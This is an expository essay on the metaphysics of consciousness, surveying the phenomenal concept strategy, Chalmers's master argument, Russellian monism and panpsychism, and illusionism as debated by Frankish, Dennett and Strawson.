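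The philosopher Philip Goff defends revelation in *Consciousness and Fundamental Reality* (2017). He contrasts transparent concepts, which reveal the nature of what they refer to, with opaque ones, which reveal nothing of it. People can have the ordinary concept of water without any idea of what water is made of. If the concept of pain were opaque in this way, someone in agony would have no idea what it is to be in agony, which Goff finds incredible. He also thinks revelation would explain why people are so much surer of their own pain than of tables.

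Goff is right that someone in agony knows more than "I am in some state or other". They know how intense the pain is, and that it is more like a burn than an itch. But this doesn't show that they know everything about its nature. Goff could answer that if materialism is true, the part they do know must be physical, although it does not seem physical to them. *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (Balog, 2012) replies by distinguishing two senses in which awareness of an experience might reveal its nature. Awareness does reveal it in the sense that the experience itself is present in the thought about it, with no description in between. But it does not reveal the experience *as* physical, because people do not analyze it in physical terms. On Balog's view, a physical property can therefore be present in a thought without the person recognizing it as physical.

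The presence of the experience in the thought also explains why the thinker can be certain of it. Balog (2023) holds in *The Abolition of Phenomena* that she cannot be wrong about being angry when she reflects on her anger, because her awareness of the anger contains it. Chalmers's account of direct phenomenal beliefs rests on the same idea. Such a belief would be true whatever the experience was made of. Similarly, someone who copies a word inside quotation marks refers to that word even if they do not know what language it comes from.

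Being certain that an experience is occurring is therefore different from knowing what the experience is. The starting-point argument begins with this certainty, but the argument from revelation requires knowing what the experience is.

### One property and two concepts

Even if revelation is false, the gap between brain processes and experience is harder to close than the gap between molecules and heat. Many materialists try to explain this difference by what is special about phenomenal concepts, an approach known as the phenomenal concept strategy. Chalmers (2006) opposes the strategy, but in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* he describes it as the next best thing to a physical explanation of consciousness, namely a physical explanation of why people find a gap.

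Brian Loar published the best-known early version in 1990. He began with recognitional concepts, which people use when they recognize something as "one of those". A hiker may recognize a certain kind of cactus without knowing any botany, while a botanist who has never seen one has a theoretical concept of it. Both concepts refer to the same kind of plant, but neither person could discover this by thinking about their own concept. The hiker recognizes the cactus by its look, which is a separate property from being that kind of cactus. Loar held that people recognize pain without relying on a separate property, because the pain itself is how it appears to them. He could therefore accept Kripke's claim that whatever feels like pain is pain, and still say that pain is a physical property that scientists think of using a different concept.

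Balog defends the version that compares a phenomenal concept to a quotation. The brain could use almost any pattern of activity to think about water, or most other things, as long as the pattern had the right connections to the thing. But when someone thinks about a pain they are feeling, the thought is about that pain because it contains the pain, as a quotation contains the words it refers to. If materialism is true, both the pain and the thought are brain states.

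Papineau used to hold a similar view. In 2002 he proposed that phenomenal concepts have the form "the experience: —", with the blank filled by an experience or an imagined copy of one. After Mary has left her room and seen a rose, she might think about seeing red and say to herself, "I am not having that experience now, or even imagining it." That thought could be true, but Papineau's proposal would make it always false, because her concept would always contain the experience or a copy of it.

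In *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, Papineau changed the account to allow for such thoughts. Someone who watches a bird stores a sensory template of it and attaches information to the template, such as that the bird eats seeds. They can also use the template to collect information about the experience of seeing the bird, such as that the experience stops when they close their eyes and goes fuzzy when they are tired. The kind of information they collect determines whether they are thinking about the bird or about the experience. Papineau adds that people can later move what they know into a mental file that they can use without perceiving or imagining anything, but in the basic case they use a version of the experience to think about it. This would explain why someone who tries to concentrate on their experience of the bird looks harder at the bird instead.

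### Mary, zombies and the sense of a gap

On this view, Mary already knew about the property of experiencing red, using a physical concept. When she leaves her room, she gains new knowledge of the same property because she forms a new, phenomenal concept of it, which she couldn't do before she had the experience.

Zombies are conceivable because a phenomenal concept contains no description of what an experience does or is made of. Carruthers and Veillet (2007), in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, point out that however much physical information people have, they can always intelligibly think that all of it might be true while *this* feeling is absent. If their concepts explain why they can think this, they could think it even in a world where zombies were impossible.

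Balog accounts for the explanatory gap in a similar way. Once chemists explain why H2O is liquid and transparent, nothing about water is left to explain, because people think of water in terms of such properties. But someone who thinks about feeling giddy by feeling giddy is not thinking of it in terms of its causes or effects, so knowing what the brain does will not explain to them why it feels like that.

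Papineau doubts that this is enough to explain why consciousness puzzles ordinary people. Philosophers disagree about whether even the facts about water can be deduced from physics by reasoning alone, and nobody is troubled by the possibility that they can't. He thinks consciousness puzzles people because they are already dualists. They ask how the brain "gives rise to" consciousness, as fire gives rise to smoke, which implies that the brain and consciousness are separate things. H2O doesn't give rise to water, because it is water. According to Papineau, Levine now also thinks that the puzzlement comes from intuitive dualism.

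In 1993 Papineau proposed a cause for this dualism, which he called the antipathetic fallacy. When people think about pain by imagining it, they undergo something a little like pain, but thinking about C-fibers doesn't hurt, so they conclude that the second thought leaves out the feeling. In one sense it does, because having the thought isn't painful, but the thought could still be about pain. Papineau now thinks that several causes may contribute to the intuition, and that finding out which ones matter is a job for empirical research.

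### Chalmers's master argument

Chalmers argues that no version of the phenomenal concept strategy can succeed. In his argument, P is the complete physical truth about the world, and C is the claim that people have concepts with whatever special features the strategy gives them. E describes people's epistemic situation, meaning which of their beliefs about consciousness are true, which are justified, and which give them substantial knowledge. The strategy works only if P explains C and C explains E.

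Chalmers also assumes that if one thing fully explains another, nobody can coherently conceive of the first without the second. He then asks whether a physical duplicate of a person could conceivably lack the special concepts.

- If it is conceivable, P does not explain C. There is now a gap between the brain and phenomenal concepts, just like the original gap between the brain and experience.
- If it is not conceivable, zombies have the special concepts too. But zombies do not share people's epistemic situation, so having the concepts does not explain it.

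The second half depends on the claim that zombies would be in a worse epistemic situation than we are. Chalmers imagines two zombies arguing about whether they are conscious in some sense that goes beyond how they function. If two people had this argument, the one who said yes would be right, but it seems that the zombie who said no would be right. Zombie Mary also learns less than Mary does when she first sees red. She gains the ability to sort red things from others, and she can think "I am in this state now", but she can't learn what the state is like because there is nothing it is like for her to be in it.

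Chalmers supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose an engineer builds a system that can put one of its own states, N, inside a thought of the form "that state: N". The engineer then replaces N with a state M, which is made of something else but does the same job. Nobody would expect the replacement to change what the system knows. So putting a state inside a thought is not enough to give a system knowledge of what the state is like. If the engineer's description of the system says from the start that N is an experience, the system would plausibly have such knowledge, but only because the description already includes experience. This is a serious problem for the hope that the comparison with quotation can explain by itself how people know what their experiences are like.

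### Replies to the master argument

One reply, which *Leaving the Dream Behind* (Murillo-Lara, 2023) attributes to Papineau, is that zombies would have "schmonscious" states instead of conscious ones, and would be related to these as people are to their experiences. Zombies' beliefs about schmonsciousness could then be just as true and well justified as people's beliefs about consciousness. Chalmers answers that nobody conceives of zombies this way. People imagine a creature whose inner life is far poorer than a person's, not one whose inner life is equally rich but different.

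Murillo-Lara has another objection to the second half of the argument. A true belief that one is in pain depends on a pain that helps to cause and justify it. Mary could not have such beliefs about her own experiences of red while in her room, because she had not yet seen red. Zombies cannot have them either, though their beliefs that they are *not* in pain would be true. A zombie is therefore not a complete psychological duplicate of a person. Murillo-Lara suggests that a materialist can say the special concepts require a person's whole psychology. Zombies would then lack those concepts and could not show that C fails to explain E.

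This reply moves the problem without solving it. If C follows only when a person's psychology is added to the physical description, then P alone does not explain C in Chalmers's sense, which is the first half of his dilemma. Murillo-Lara answers this with an argument from Andreas Elpidorou, who says the gap between the brain and phenomenal concepts is no worse than the original gap. Materialists of this kind have already accepted the original gap and never promised to close it.

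Balog develops this answer in more detail. She points out that the special concepts can be described in two ways, and that the answers to Chalmers's questions depend on which description is used.

| How one describes the special concepts | Does P explain them without a gap? | Do they explain people's epistemic situation? |
|---|---|---|
| In physical terms | Yes | No |
| In phenomenal terms | No | Yes |

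Balog accepts that neither description does both jobs. But if materialism is true, both describe the same fact. Whether one fact explains another without a gap can depend on how people describe them, so the table does not show that phenomenal concepts are nonphysical. To conclude that they are, Chalmers would have to assume that a gap in explanation implies a gap in reality, which is what the strategy was meant to challenge.

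Chalmers anticipates this reply. He says that if materialists need another reason to deny that explanatory gaps imply gaps in reality, the appeal to phenomenal concepts adds nothing to their defense. Balog calls the result a stalemate, in which each side can defend itself if allowed its own central assumption.

Chalmers and Balog could both be right. Chalmers says his argument shows only that the phenomenal concept strategy does not support this kind of materialism, not that this materialism is false. Balog claims only that materialists do not have to give up their view. The strategy gives a consistent account of how materialism could be true even though it seems false, but someone who doubts that a physical process could be an experience will also doubt that such a process could be part of a phenomenal concept.

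Yetter-Chappell, in *Dissolving Type-B Physicalism*, attacks the strategy from the opposite direction. Type-B physicalism holds that there is a gap in what people can work out but not in what exists. Yetter-Chappell imagines an agent with complete physical knowledge and phenomenal concepts, whose wiring lets her immediately work out which experiences go with which physical states. She argues that the agent would know this a priori (without relying on observation), so an ideal thinker would not face a gap. A type-B physicalist could reply that an agent can be wired to reach the right answer without being able to see why it is right. Someone whose brain was wired to pass from "lightning" to "electric charges" would also get the right answer, but most people would not call this a priori knowledge. If Yetter-Chappell is right, the gap comes from how human brains are wired, and materialists were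 wrong to treat it as unavoidable for anyone with phenomenal concepts.

### What the view denies and what it leaves unexplained

Materialists of this kind accept that pain hurts and that people know when they are in pain and what it is like. They reject revelation, and with it the assumption that people would notice if their experiences were physical. Chalmers classifies the view as weak illusionism, which holds that experience exists but lacks some of the properties it seems to have. Papineau objects to the label because it groups standard materialists with philosophers who deny that experience exists.

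The main positive reason to believe the identity comes from what experiences cause. Suppose someone touches a hot stove, feels pain and pulls their hand away. Physiologists can in principle trace the movement back through muscles and nerves to earlier physical events, and it seems they would never need to mention anything nonphysical. As Balog notes, philosophers including Papineau and Barry Loewer argue that this leaves a dualist with three unattractive options. Either the pain did not move the hand, or the movement had two separate causes, each enough to produce it, or some physical events do not have a complete physical cause. If the pain was a brain process, it moved the hand the way brain processes usually do. This argument is strong but not conclusive, because a dualist can accept one of the three options.

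Even if the identity is true, nobody can say why *this* brain process is *this* feeling. Papineau thinks there is nothing to explain. Someone who has learned that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens can ask why he used two names, but not why Twain was Clemens. However, his answer does not close the explanatory gap that Levine described. Scientists still have to match experiences to brain processes by collecting reports, and a materialist then accepts each identity because it is the simplest explanation of the match.

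The evidence may also fail to determine which identity is correct, as with Levine's hydraulic aliens. Dualists are no better off, because they need laws connecting brain processes with experiences, and they cannot explain why those laws hold or test whether they apply to the aliens. Materialists leave as many connections unexplained as dualists do, but they posit one fewer kind of thing.

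## Experience as the inner nature of the physical

Anyone who finds it incredible that pain could be a brain process must have some idea of what brain processes are like. In the 1920s, Bertrand Russell and Arthur Eddington argued that people learn less about this from physics than they suppose, because physics describes how matter is arranged and how it behaves but not what it is in itself. Russellian monism, the view that grew out of this argument, holds that experience, or something closely related to it, is the inner nature of what physics describes. If so, people's certainty about their experience gives them information about matter that physics does not provide.

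### Eddington's elephant

Eddington explained the limits of physics with an examination question about an elephant sliding down a grassy hill. The candidate reads that the elephant's mass is two tons, and can then ignore the elephant itself. Two tons is where the pointer stopped when someone put the elephant on a weighing machine. The slope is a reading on a protractor, the soft turf becomes a coefficient of friction, and the answer is a reading on a watch.

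Definitions in physics are circular, so they do not specify the inner nature of physical things. Electric force is what makes a charge move, and a charge is what exerts electric force. Eddington thought one could rewrite atomic physics in the nonsense words of "Jabberwocky" without loss, as long as the numbers stayed the same. If oxygen has eight slithy toves and nitrogen has seven, a chemist can still predict that an oxygen atom that loses one will pass for nitrogen.

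He then imagined a physicist who examines a living brain, finds only the usual atoms and fields of force, and wonders how they could think. Eddington answered that physics cannot describe what an atom is in itself, so it gives no reason to deny that atoms could make up something that thinks. The pointer readings belong to some unknown background, and he found it "rather silly" to assume that this background is inconsistent with thought and then ask where thought comes from. He believed that he had an insight into the background of his own brain that came from no instrument, and that he found consciousness there. He expected the background of other things to be continuous with this, though not always conscious. According to the Gifford Lectures website, he moved on to an openly idealist position in his next chapter.

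Russell (1950), in *Mind and Matter*, was more guarded. He was certain of his experience of seeing a chair, even if he was dreaming, but that experience did not exist independently of him. The chair described by physics would exist independently of him, if it existed at all, but he could only infer its existence and the abstract features of its layout in space and time. He concluded, in a passage reprinted in *Bertrand Russell Quotes*, that people know the intrinsic quality of physical events only when these are mental events that they directly experience. They therefore cannot say whether the physical world outside their heads is like the mental world.

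Russell also meant less by "experience" than most of his followers do. In the same essay he wrote that experience consists in the influence of past occurrences on present reactions. On this account, a ticket clerk has experience that a ticket machine lacks, but a dry river bed has something a little like memory, because its channel guides the next flood. Since this defines experience by what it does, the essay gives limited support to the view that matter has feelings.

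### From structure to experience

The argument that later philosophers drew from Russell and Eddington has five steps:

1. Physics describes only the structure and behavior of matter.
2. Something must have that structure and do the behaving.
3. In the case of their own experience, people know what this something is like in itself.
4. The rest of matter is probably not completely different.
5. So experience, or something akin to it, may be what has the structure that physics describes.

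The conclusion would help answer two familiar arguments against materialism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* explains that Mary could have learned the whole structure of the world from her black-and-white lessons without learning its inner nature. When she sees red, she might then learn a physical truth that her books omitted. Similarly, people who think they are imagining a zombie may be imagining a creature that copies only a person's structure. A complete duplicate would copy the inner nature too, and would be conscious. Goff, in *Russellian Monism*, describes the view as combining the dualist claim that physical science alone cannot explain consciousness with the physicalist claim that consciousness belongs to the physical world of causes and effects.

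But the third step requires more than certainty that an experience is occurring. Balog and other materialists who reject revelation can agree with Eddington that pointer readings leave out the nature of matter, and add that introspection leaves out much of it too. A Russellian monist has to defend at least a partial form of revelation, in which feeling pain shows a person some, if not all, of what pain is.

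The fourth step generalizes from a single, unusual case. Someone who had only been inside one building, a theater, would be rash to conclude that most buildings have a stage. Eddington could reply that it would be just as rash to conclude that no other building has one. This reply seems right, so his argument is better at removing an objection to the idea that experience is physical than at showing that experience is everywhere.

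### Strawson's real materialism

Galen Strawson thinks there is a stronger argument. In *Realistic Monism* (2006), he begins by separating physicalism from "physicSalism", his name for the belief that the terms of physics can in principle capture the whole nature of reality. He rejects physicSalism but calls himself a physicalist. He uses "physical" to mean whatever general kind of thing tables, chairs and experiences are. He accepts that experience is "really just neurons firing", but he thinks there is more to neurons than any physics or neurophysiology could record.

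This is why Strawson calls his view "real materialism" and claims to deny nothing. He accepts every result of physics and every experience, and rejects only the assumption that physics fully describes the things it refers to. When critics objected that this was not materialism, Strawson allowed that one might call the view "experiential-and-non-experiential monism". He also grants that his use of "physical" is in one sense vacuous, so his agreement with other materialists is partly verbal. By his definition, no discovery about experience could show that it is nonphysical.

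Strawson's case for panpsychism rests on a claim about emergence. Water is liquid although no single molecule of it is, and this is easy to understand because liquidity just is molecules sliding past one another. Strawson thinks experience could not emerge in this way from matter that wholly lacks it. He compares the idea to making an extended object out of points that have no size, which he considers absurd. If nothing about the parts accounted for the experience, he argues, its appearance would be a miracle each time. He concludes that at least some of the basic constituents of matter must already involve experience.

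A materialist can agree that matter does not produce experience by a miracle. If pain is a certain pattern of firing neurons, then the neurons account for it completely, whether or not anyone can see how. Strawson insists that his claim is about what matter could produce, not what people can understand. But he thinks unfeeling matter could not produce experience mainly because nobody can make sense of how it would, which is the explanatory gap again.

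### Combining small experiences

Panpsychists think that basic particles have experiences, though not human ones such as toothaches. These experiences may be utterly unlike ours, and the philosopher Amy Kind has asked whether they should count as experiences at all. Panpsychists also have to explain how many small experiences could combine into a single larger one, since a person has one point of view but a brain made of an enormous number of particles. This is called the combination problem.

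William James described the difficulty in 1890: it seems that any number of subjects could exist together without forming a further subject. If seven people in separate rooms each hear one note of a tune, nobody hears the tune, and moving them into one room would not create an eighth listener. The qualities of experience raise a related puzzle, because the experience of a clear blue sky seems simple and nothing about it suggests a vast number of ingredients.

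Derk Pereboom answers the puzzle about qualities with an idea from Leibniz, that introspection may fail to reveal the parts of an experience. A taste can seem simple even though it combines sweet, sour and salty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reply partial, because it shows that people cannot rule out the ingredients by introspection but does not explain how the ingredients produce the experience. The reply also creates a problem for anyone who relied on experience to reveal the inner nature of matter. If people can fail to notice that their experience has billions of parts, a materialist can say that they also fail to notice that it is neural.

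Philip Goff takes the problem seriously enough to give up the picture of small experiences building large ones. According to Carpenter (2018), in *Neutral Monism Against the Qualiophiles*, Goff appeals to Descartes's method of doubt to establish that experience is real and irreducible, but denies that anyone can find an intelligible link between basic experiences and ordinary human consciousness. His panpsychism differs from Strawson's in three main ways:

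- Goff does not call it physicalism, a word he uses for the view that physical science can in principle give a complete account of the world.
- In his 2017 book he treats the basic experience as belonging to the whole cosmos. Strawson, for the sake of argument, assumes many basic constituents, though he suspects that there may be only one.
- In a 2015 paper he allows that human consciousness might be caused by more basic properties instead of consisting in them.

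When Goff starts from the cosmos, he faces the reverse problem of explaining how one vast subject could contain many limited ones. The biological idealism that Bekkers and Ciaunica proposed in 2026 has the same difficulty, because it posits a single field and many living individuals. If basic properties cause human consciousness, it does not have to be built from them, but extra laws are needed to connect the two, and critics object that dualists need the same kind of laws. Carpenter adds that Goff's conception of consciousness is so far removed from science that it gives no grounds for identifying consciousness with any known property of the body.

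Other Russellian monists suppose that the inner nature of matter is not felt, but makes up feelings when suitably arranged. This view is called panprotopsychism, and it fits Eddington's remark that the background is not always conscious. Strawson and Goff object that it faces a new version of the Mary argument, because she could apparently learn all about these unfelt properties in her room and still not know what red looks like. Torin Alter replies that the colorless language of science might not be able to convey them. That would protect the view from the objection, but it would also leave people with very little idea of what these properties are.

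### Experience as the cause

The best reason to accept Russellian monism may be that it gives experience a causal role. As the case of the hot stove showed, dualists have trouble saying what pain contributes if physical events already explain what people do. Chalmers uses the term "realizationism" for the view that experience realizes, or carries out, the processes that lead people to judge that they are conscious. An engineer can describe a valve by its function without mentioning brass, even if a piece of brass controls the flow in a particular machine. Similarly, a scientist could describe the brain correctly without mentioning experience, even if experience did the causing.

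Chalmers is drawn to a version on which experience carries out the processes that make information available for reasoning, report and control. Realizationists need not be panpsychists. Materialists who hold that experience is a biological process and dualists who hold that it acts on the brain can both say that it carries out these processes. Chalmers considers this the most promising approach for people who reject illusionism, but he worries that the structure of the processes may seem to explain people's judgments even without experience.

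Robert Howell's objection to Russellian monism makes the worry more specific. If some other inner nature could have given electrons the same negative charge, then their actual one appears to be "just along for the causal ride". One reply is that a cause can be real even if something else could have produced the same effect, just as a brass key opens a door that a steel key would also have opened. But the key works because of its shape, and any rigid metal would do. If experience is like the brass, something has to fill its role, but whether it feels like agony or delight makes no difference to the effect.

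According to Hedda Hassel Mørch's theory of phenomenal powers, as Chalmers describes it, experiences are causal powers by their very nature. Pain is the natural example, since it seems no accident that something that hurts makes people want it to stop. On a strong version of the theory, only experience could play certain causal roles, including those that lead people to say they are conscious, so it would be no coincidence that what they say is true. But then an unfeeling creature with a person's exact structure is impossible, and Mørch's defenders have to explain why such a creature seems possible, just as ordinary materialists have to explain why zombies do.

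### Whether structure needs anything behind it

All these views assume that structure must belong to something that is more than structure. In Pereboom's formulation of this step, quoted by Hiddleston (2019) in *Dispositional and categorical properties, and Russellian Monism*, the most basic properties physics reveals are all dispositional, that is, tendencies to produce certain effects. Many people find it intuitive that a tendency needs some further property to explain it, as a ball's roundness explains its tendency to roll. Hiddleston disputes whether this distinction between tendencies and the properties that explain them applies to physics in the way the argument requires.

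The ball is a weaker example than it looks, because its roundness is itself an arrangement of its parts. It shows that one structure can explain another, but not that there must be something besides structure at the fundamental level. Some philosophers of physics think there is only structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, James Ladyman distinguished two forms of structural realism in 1998. The epistemic form holds roughly that people can know only the structure of the world. The ontic form, which he argued for, holds roughly that structure is what the world fundamentally is.

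Chalmers calls views of this kind respectable but says that they seem to leave a world without substance or qualities. Someone who is certain of having experiences may add that at least one quality exists, the way their own pain feels. The starting-point argument helps the Russellian monist most here, but only if the feeling is not a matter of structure. A functionalist would deny that, and nobody can settle the question just by being sure that the pain is there.

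What underlies physical structure could also have nothing to do with experience. Pereboom discusses several candidates of this kind. One is solidity as John Locke understood it, the property that explains why two bodies cannot occupy the same place. But Mary could apparently understand solidity without leaving her room. If she could, adding it to the physical account would not explain what she learns when she sees red.

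### Predictions

No measurement could show whether experience lies behind an electron's charge. Russellian monists usually leave the equations of physics as they are, so they expect the same measurement results as everyone else. Eddington conceded that physicists gain little by embedding a pointer reading in something deeper, since they then have "the extra trouble of digging it out again". A theory in which experience changed how brains behave could in principle make new predictions, but those predictions would require physics to be incomplete, which ordinary materialists deny.

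A panpsychist can reply that the ordinary materialist's claim is no easier to test. Panpsychists and materialists both expect brain scans and reports of pain to go together, and the materialist's claim that the pain *is* the brain process adds no prediction about the scans. The choice between the two views has to rest on other grounds, such as simplicity and how much each explains. Panpsychists claim to explain more, because they do not have to explain how feeling arises from unfeeling matter.

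Panpsychists cannot claim that advantage until they solve the combination problem. Chalmers thinks they must also explain how the combined experience leads people to report it. Without a solution to the combination problem, the claim that every particle in an octopus has some experience does not imply that the octopus itself has any. Panpsychists who want to know whether it does would have to study its nervous system and behavior, just as materialists do.

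## Illusionism, and what it denies

Strong illusionists deny that experience exists, while dualists, panpsychists and most materialists accept that it does but disagree about what it is. Strong illusionists hold that seeing red and feeling pain lack the felt qualities people believe they have, and that the brain produces this false belief. They therefore reject the first step of the starting-point argument, "I am certain that I am having an experience", at least when "experience" means something that gives rise to the hard problem.

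### Looking for the trick

The philosopher Keith Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, asks how scientists should respond to someone who seems to move objects by thought alone. They could accept the power as real and revise physics to make room for it. They could accept it as real and explain it by a known force, such as electromagnetism. Or they could conclude that nobody has such a power and look for the trick. Frankish divides theories of consciousness in the same way:

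- Radical realists accept that experience exists and think nobody can explain it without a major change in science. Dualists and Russellian monists belong here.
- Conservative realists accept that experience exists and expect present-day science, or a modest extension of it, to explain it. Most materialists belong here.
- Illusionists deny that experience exists and try to explain why it seems to.

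Frankish accepts that people see, hear and have toothaches. He thinks these are complex physical states that people can recognize by introspection, but that introspection gives a partial and distorted view of them. In his view, it bundles their chemistry, the information they carry and their effects on mood and motivation, and represents the whole as one simple feel. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Georges Rey, in which a child at the movies thinks the cartoon animals are real because the child cannot pick out the separate frames.

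He calls the physical properties that people misrepresent in this way quasi-phenomenal. Quasi-phenomenal redness, for example, is whatever property of a visual state typically makes introspection represent the state as having a reddish feel, though the property is neither reddish nor felt.

The table shows where the three groups differ about someone with a toothache.

| Claim | Radical realist | Conservative realist | Illusionist |
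|---|---|---|---|
| The person is in a state that makes them want relief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They can recognize this state by introspection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The state seems to them to have a felt quality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It really has a felt quality | Yes | Yes | No |
| The felt quality is physical in the ordinary sense | No | Yes | There is no such quality |

Frankish accepts that his view makes everyone a zombie, if a zombie is a physical duplicate of a person that lacks only experience. But he rejects the usual description of zombies as creatures with no inner life. He thinks an inner life consists in representing one's own states to oneself, which a zombie would do exactly as people do. Most readers will feel that he has changed the meaning of "inner life". Frankish grants that illusionists still have to show how such representations could amount to the inner life people have.

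He also expects people to go on talking about how things feel. Someone who comes out of *King Lear* saying that Lear's anguish was heartbreaking is not mistaken, even though nobody on the stage was in anguish. The comparison is limited, because a realist will say that the audience's own sadness was real, while an illusionist has to treat that sadness as another state that only seems to have a feel.

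The philosopher James Tartaglia accepts illusionism but thinks it undermines materialism. He argues that people relied on experience to build their physical picture of the world, so if experience is illusory, they cannot be confident that the picture describes ultimate reality. Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, replies that the illusion concerns only the apparent feel of seeing. Someone can be right that there is a red mailbox in front of them and wrong that seeing it has a reddish feel. On his view, science depends only on the first kind of judgment, such as a chemist's judgment about the color of litmus paper.

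### Strong and weak illusionism

The view described so far is strong illusionism. Weak illusionists hold that felt qualities are real but lack some of the features they seem to have. They might say that the reddish feel of seeing a tomato is a physical property of the brain, but that introspection misrepresents it as private, impossible to describe, and intrinsic (independent of its relations to anything else). Frankish defends strong illusionism and cites the philosopher Peter Carruthers's 2000 theory as an example of the weak kind. Balog describes her own materialism as weak illusionism.

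Frankish thinks weak illusionism is unstable. He asks what is left of the feel once the weak illusionist has taken away privacy, indescribability and the rest. If all that is left is whatever makes people think there is a feel, the weak illusionist has become a strong one. If something more is left, the weak illusionist has to say what it is and how it could be physical, and Frankish doubts that anyone can do both.

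Balog could answer that what is left is the way pain hurts, which people know by having it and cannot define in other terms. Frankish allows that materialists can resist his argument if they accept an explanatory gap, as Balog does. Frankish's argument is much stronger against materialists who claim to have explained how experience arises from the brain.

Philosophers can be hard to sort into the two groups. Place and Smart said sensations were real processes in the brain, but Frankish counts them as denying phenomenal properties, which Place called "mythological". The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey once described consciousness as a magic show the brain puts on for itself. He now rejects the label "illusionist", partly because he thinks it invites ridicule, and calls himself a realist or "surrealist", though Frankish suspects he is still an illusionist.

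### Dennett's denial of qualia

In 1988 Daniel Dennett defined "qualia" as "the ways things seem to us", a definition that *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) still quotes. Almost nobody would deny that things seem some way to people. Dennett argued against the further idea that these ways of seeming are private, indescribable and intrinsic qualities with which people are directly acquainted.

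Dennett later compared consciousness to the icons on a computer screen. A file's icon looks nothing like the circuits that store the file, but people can move the file by dragging the icon, without understanding the circuits. Dennett thought introspection similarly gives people a simplified and useful picture of what their brains are doing. He stressed that there is no inner screen and nobody inside watching it, and that the illusion exists only in the judgments people make about their inner lives.

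Dennett also offered an explanation of why nobody corrects a speaker's sincere report of how things seem. He thought the speaker's authority might be like a novelist's. Readers can't correct a novelist about the color of the heroine's eyes, because the novelist decides the color rather than observing it.

One of Dennett's arguments, as Frankish reports it, concerns pictures in which a patch repeatedly changes color, with a brief blank between versions. Many viewers fail to notice the change, although their visual systems must register it at some level. Dennett asks realists whether the viewers' experience was changing all along. If it was, people do not have authority over their own experience. If it started to change only when they noticed, experience looks like a product of their judgments. Dennett concludes that the idea of a phenomenal property is a mess.

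A realist can accept that the experience was changing unnoticed. That means giving up self-intimation, which the starting-point argument does not need.

### Strawson and Dennett in 2018

In his March 2018 New York Review of Books essay *The Consciousness Deniers*, Galen Strawson attacked Dennett and others, and called the denial of experience the silliest claim ever made. He gave the example of a person who is hypnotized to feel intense pain. Strawson argued that the pain is not an illusion, even though the person has no injury, because "to seem to feel pain is to be in pain", and there can be no difference here between how things seem and how they are.

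Strawson expected the reply that nobody was denying experience, only saying what it is. He answered with the Pizza Theory, which says that consciousness is really just pizza. Its supporters could say that they believed in consciousness, since they believed in pizza. But people know what experience is like, and they know it isn't pizza, so the theory in effect denies experience. Strawson thought the same of the theory that experience is just behavior. He admitted that this begs the question against his opponents, but thought that doing so was sometimes the right response. He added that if Dennett was correct, nobody had ever really suffered.

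In a letter of reply, *Magic, Illusions, and Zombies*, Dennett wrote that "of course, consciousness exists" but that it isn't what most people think it is. He denied only that there was conscious experience "in the sense that Strawson insists upon". He took that sense to involve direct acquaintance with fundamental properties, and he found it strange to suppose that anyone could learn the essential nature of something just by undergoing it. Cancer patients, for example, know how their illness seems to them without being experts on the nature of cancer.

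Strawson answered by quoting Dennett's books and papers. In 1991 Dennett had written that "We're all zombies". He added in a footnote that quoting this out of context would be desperately dishonest, so Strawson supplied the context, including Dennett's definition of a zombie as something that behaves like a human being but isn't conscious. In 2007 Dennett had written that if materialism is true, "there are no real seemings". Strawson concluded that Dennett believed in consciousness only in a sense in which a zombie would have it too.

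Strawson believes that pain hurts, and also that having a pain shows a person something fundamental about its nature. Dennett's letter argues mainly against the second belief, which many materialists who think that pain hurts also reject. His remark about cancer works well against that belief but not against the first. Strawson's quotations suggest that Dennett rejected the first as well, at least if "hurts" refers to anything beyond what pain does, so someone who read only the letter could easily underestimate how much he was denying.

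### Whether an illusion is itself an experience

Strawson's remark about hypnosis raises the best-known objection to illusionism. A mirage is an illusion of water, and a traveler who sees one is having an experience, though not of water. If all illusions are experiences, then an illusion of experience would itself be an experience, and so experience would exist.

The objection depends on what "seem" means. If seeming to be in pain means having an experience that feels like pain, anyone who seems to be in pain has an experience. But Frankish means that the person's introspection represents them as being in pain, and something can represent a feature it does not have. For example, a lobby control panel can show an alarm sounding on the third floor when that floor is silent and the panel itself makes no noise.

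Chalmers accepts this reply, though he thinks strong illusionism is false. When people wrongly think that their visual experience is detailed all the way to the edges, their mistake can be a false judgment rather than a further experience of detail. Chalmers thinks a strong illusionist can coherently say the same about all experience. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, cites him for the objection that there is something it is like to undergo the illusion, but he raised that objection in order to reject it.

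Strawson's hypnosis case does not change this. It shows that someone can be in pain without an injury, and an illusionist agrees, because the hypnotized person represents themselves just as an injured person would. The dispute is over whether either of them has anything more than that representation.

Even so, the reply is hard to grasp. François Kammerer, whose view Frankish summarizes, attributes the difficulty to people's ordinary idea of an illusion, in which a mirage affects the mind just as real water would. On that idea, an illusion of pain would have to affect the mind just as pain does, so it would have to be pain. Illusionists therefore have to use "illusion" in a more technical sense, to mean a false representation that the mind reliably produces.

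The philosopher Jesse Prinz makes a more practical objection. Someone looking at a tree in autumn seems to see many more shades than they have beliefs about, so an illusion consisting only of beliefs would be too coarse. Frankish answers that the illusion may also draw on the detailed information in the visual system, which need not be felt. This is possible, but only a sketch of an explanation. The reply to the original objection shows that illusionism is coherent but gives no reason to think it is true.

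### Defining experience by example

Dennett and Strawson could not agree on what Dennett was denying, and other philosophers have looked for a definition of experience that both sides could use. Eric Schwitzgebel proposed one based on examples. He lists clear cases, such as feeling a toothache or seeing red, and clear non-cases, such as the growth of one's fingernails. He defines experience as the most obvious feature, by the standards of everyday psychology, that the cases have and the non-cases lack. The definition does not mention privacy, intrinsicness or anything nonphysical.

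Frankish accepts Schwitzgebel's definition and says that it gives both sides a neutral description of what they are trying to explain. Illusionists agree that toothaches and sights share something that fingernail growth lacks, but they think it is a physical property that leads people to judge that these states have a feel. Frankish had challenged realists to describe a kind of feel that illusionists would have to deny but materialists could accept. He says that Schwitzgebel's definition does not meet this challenge, because illusionists don't need to deny what it describes.

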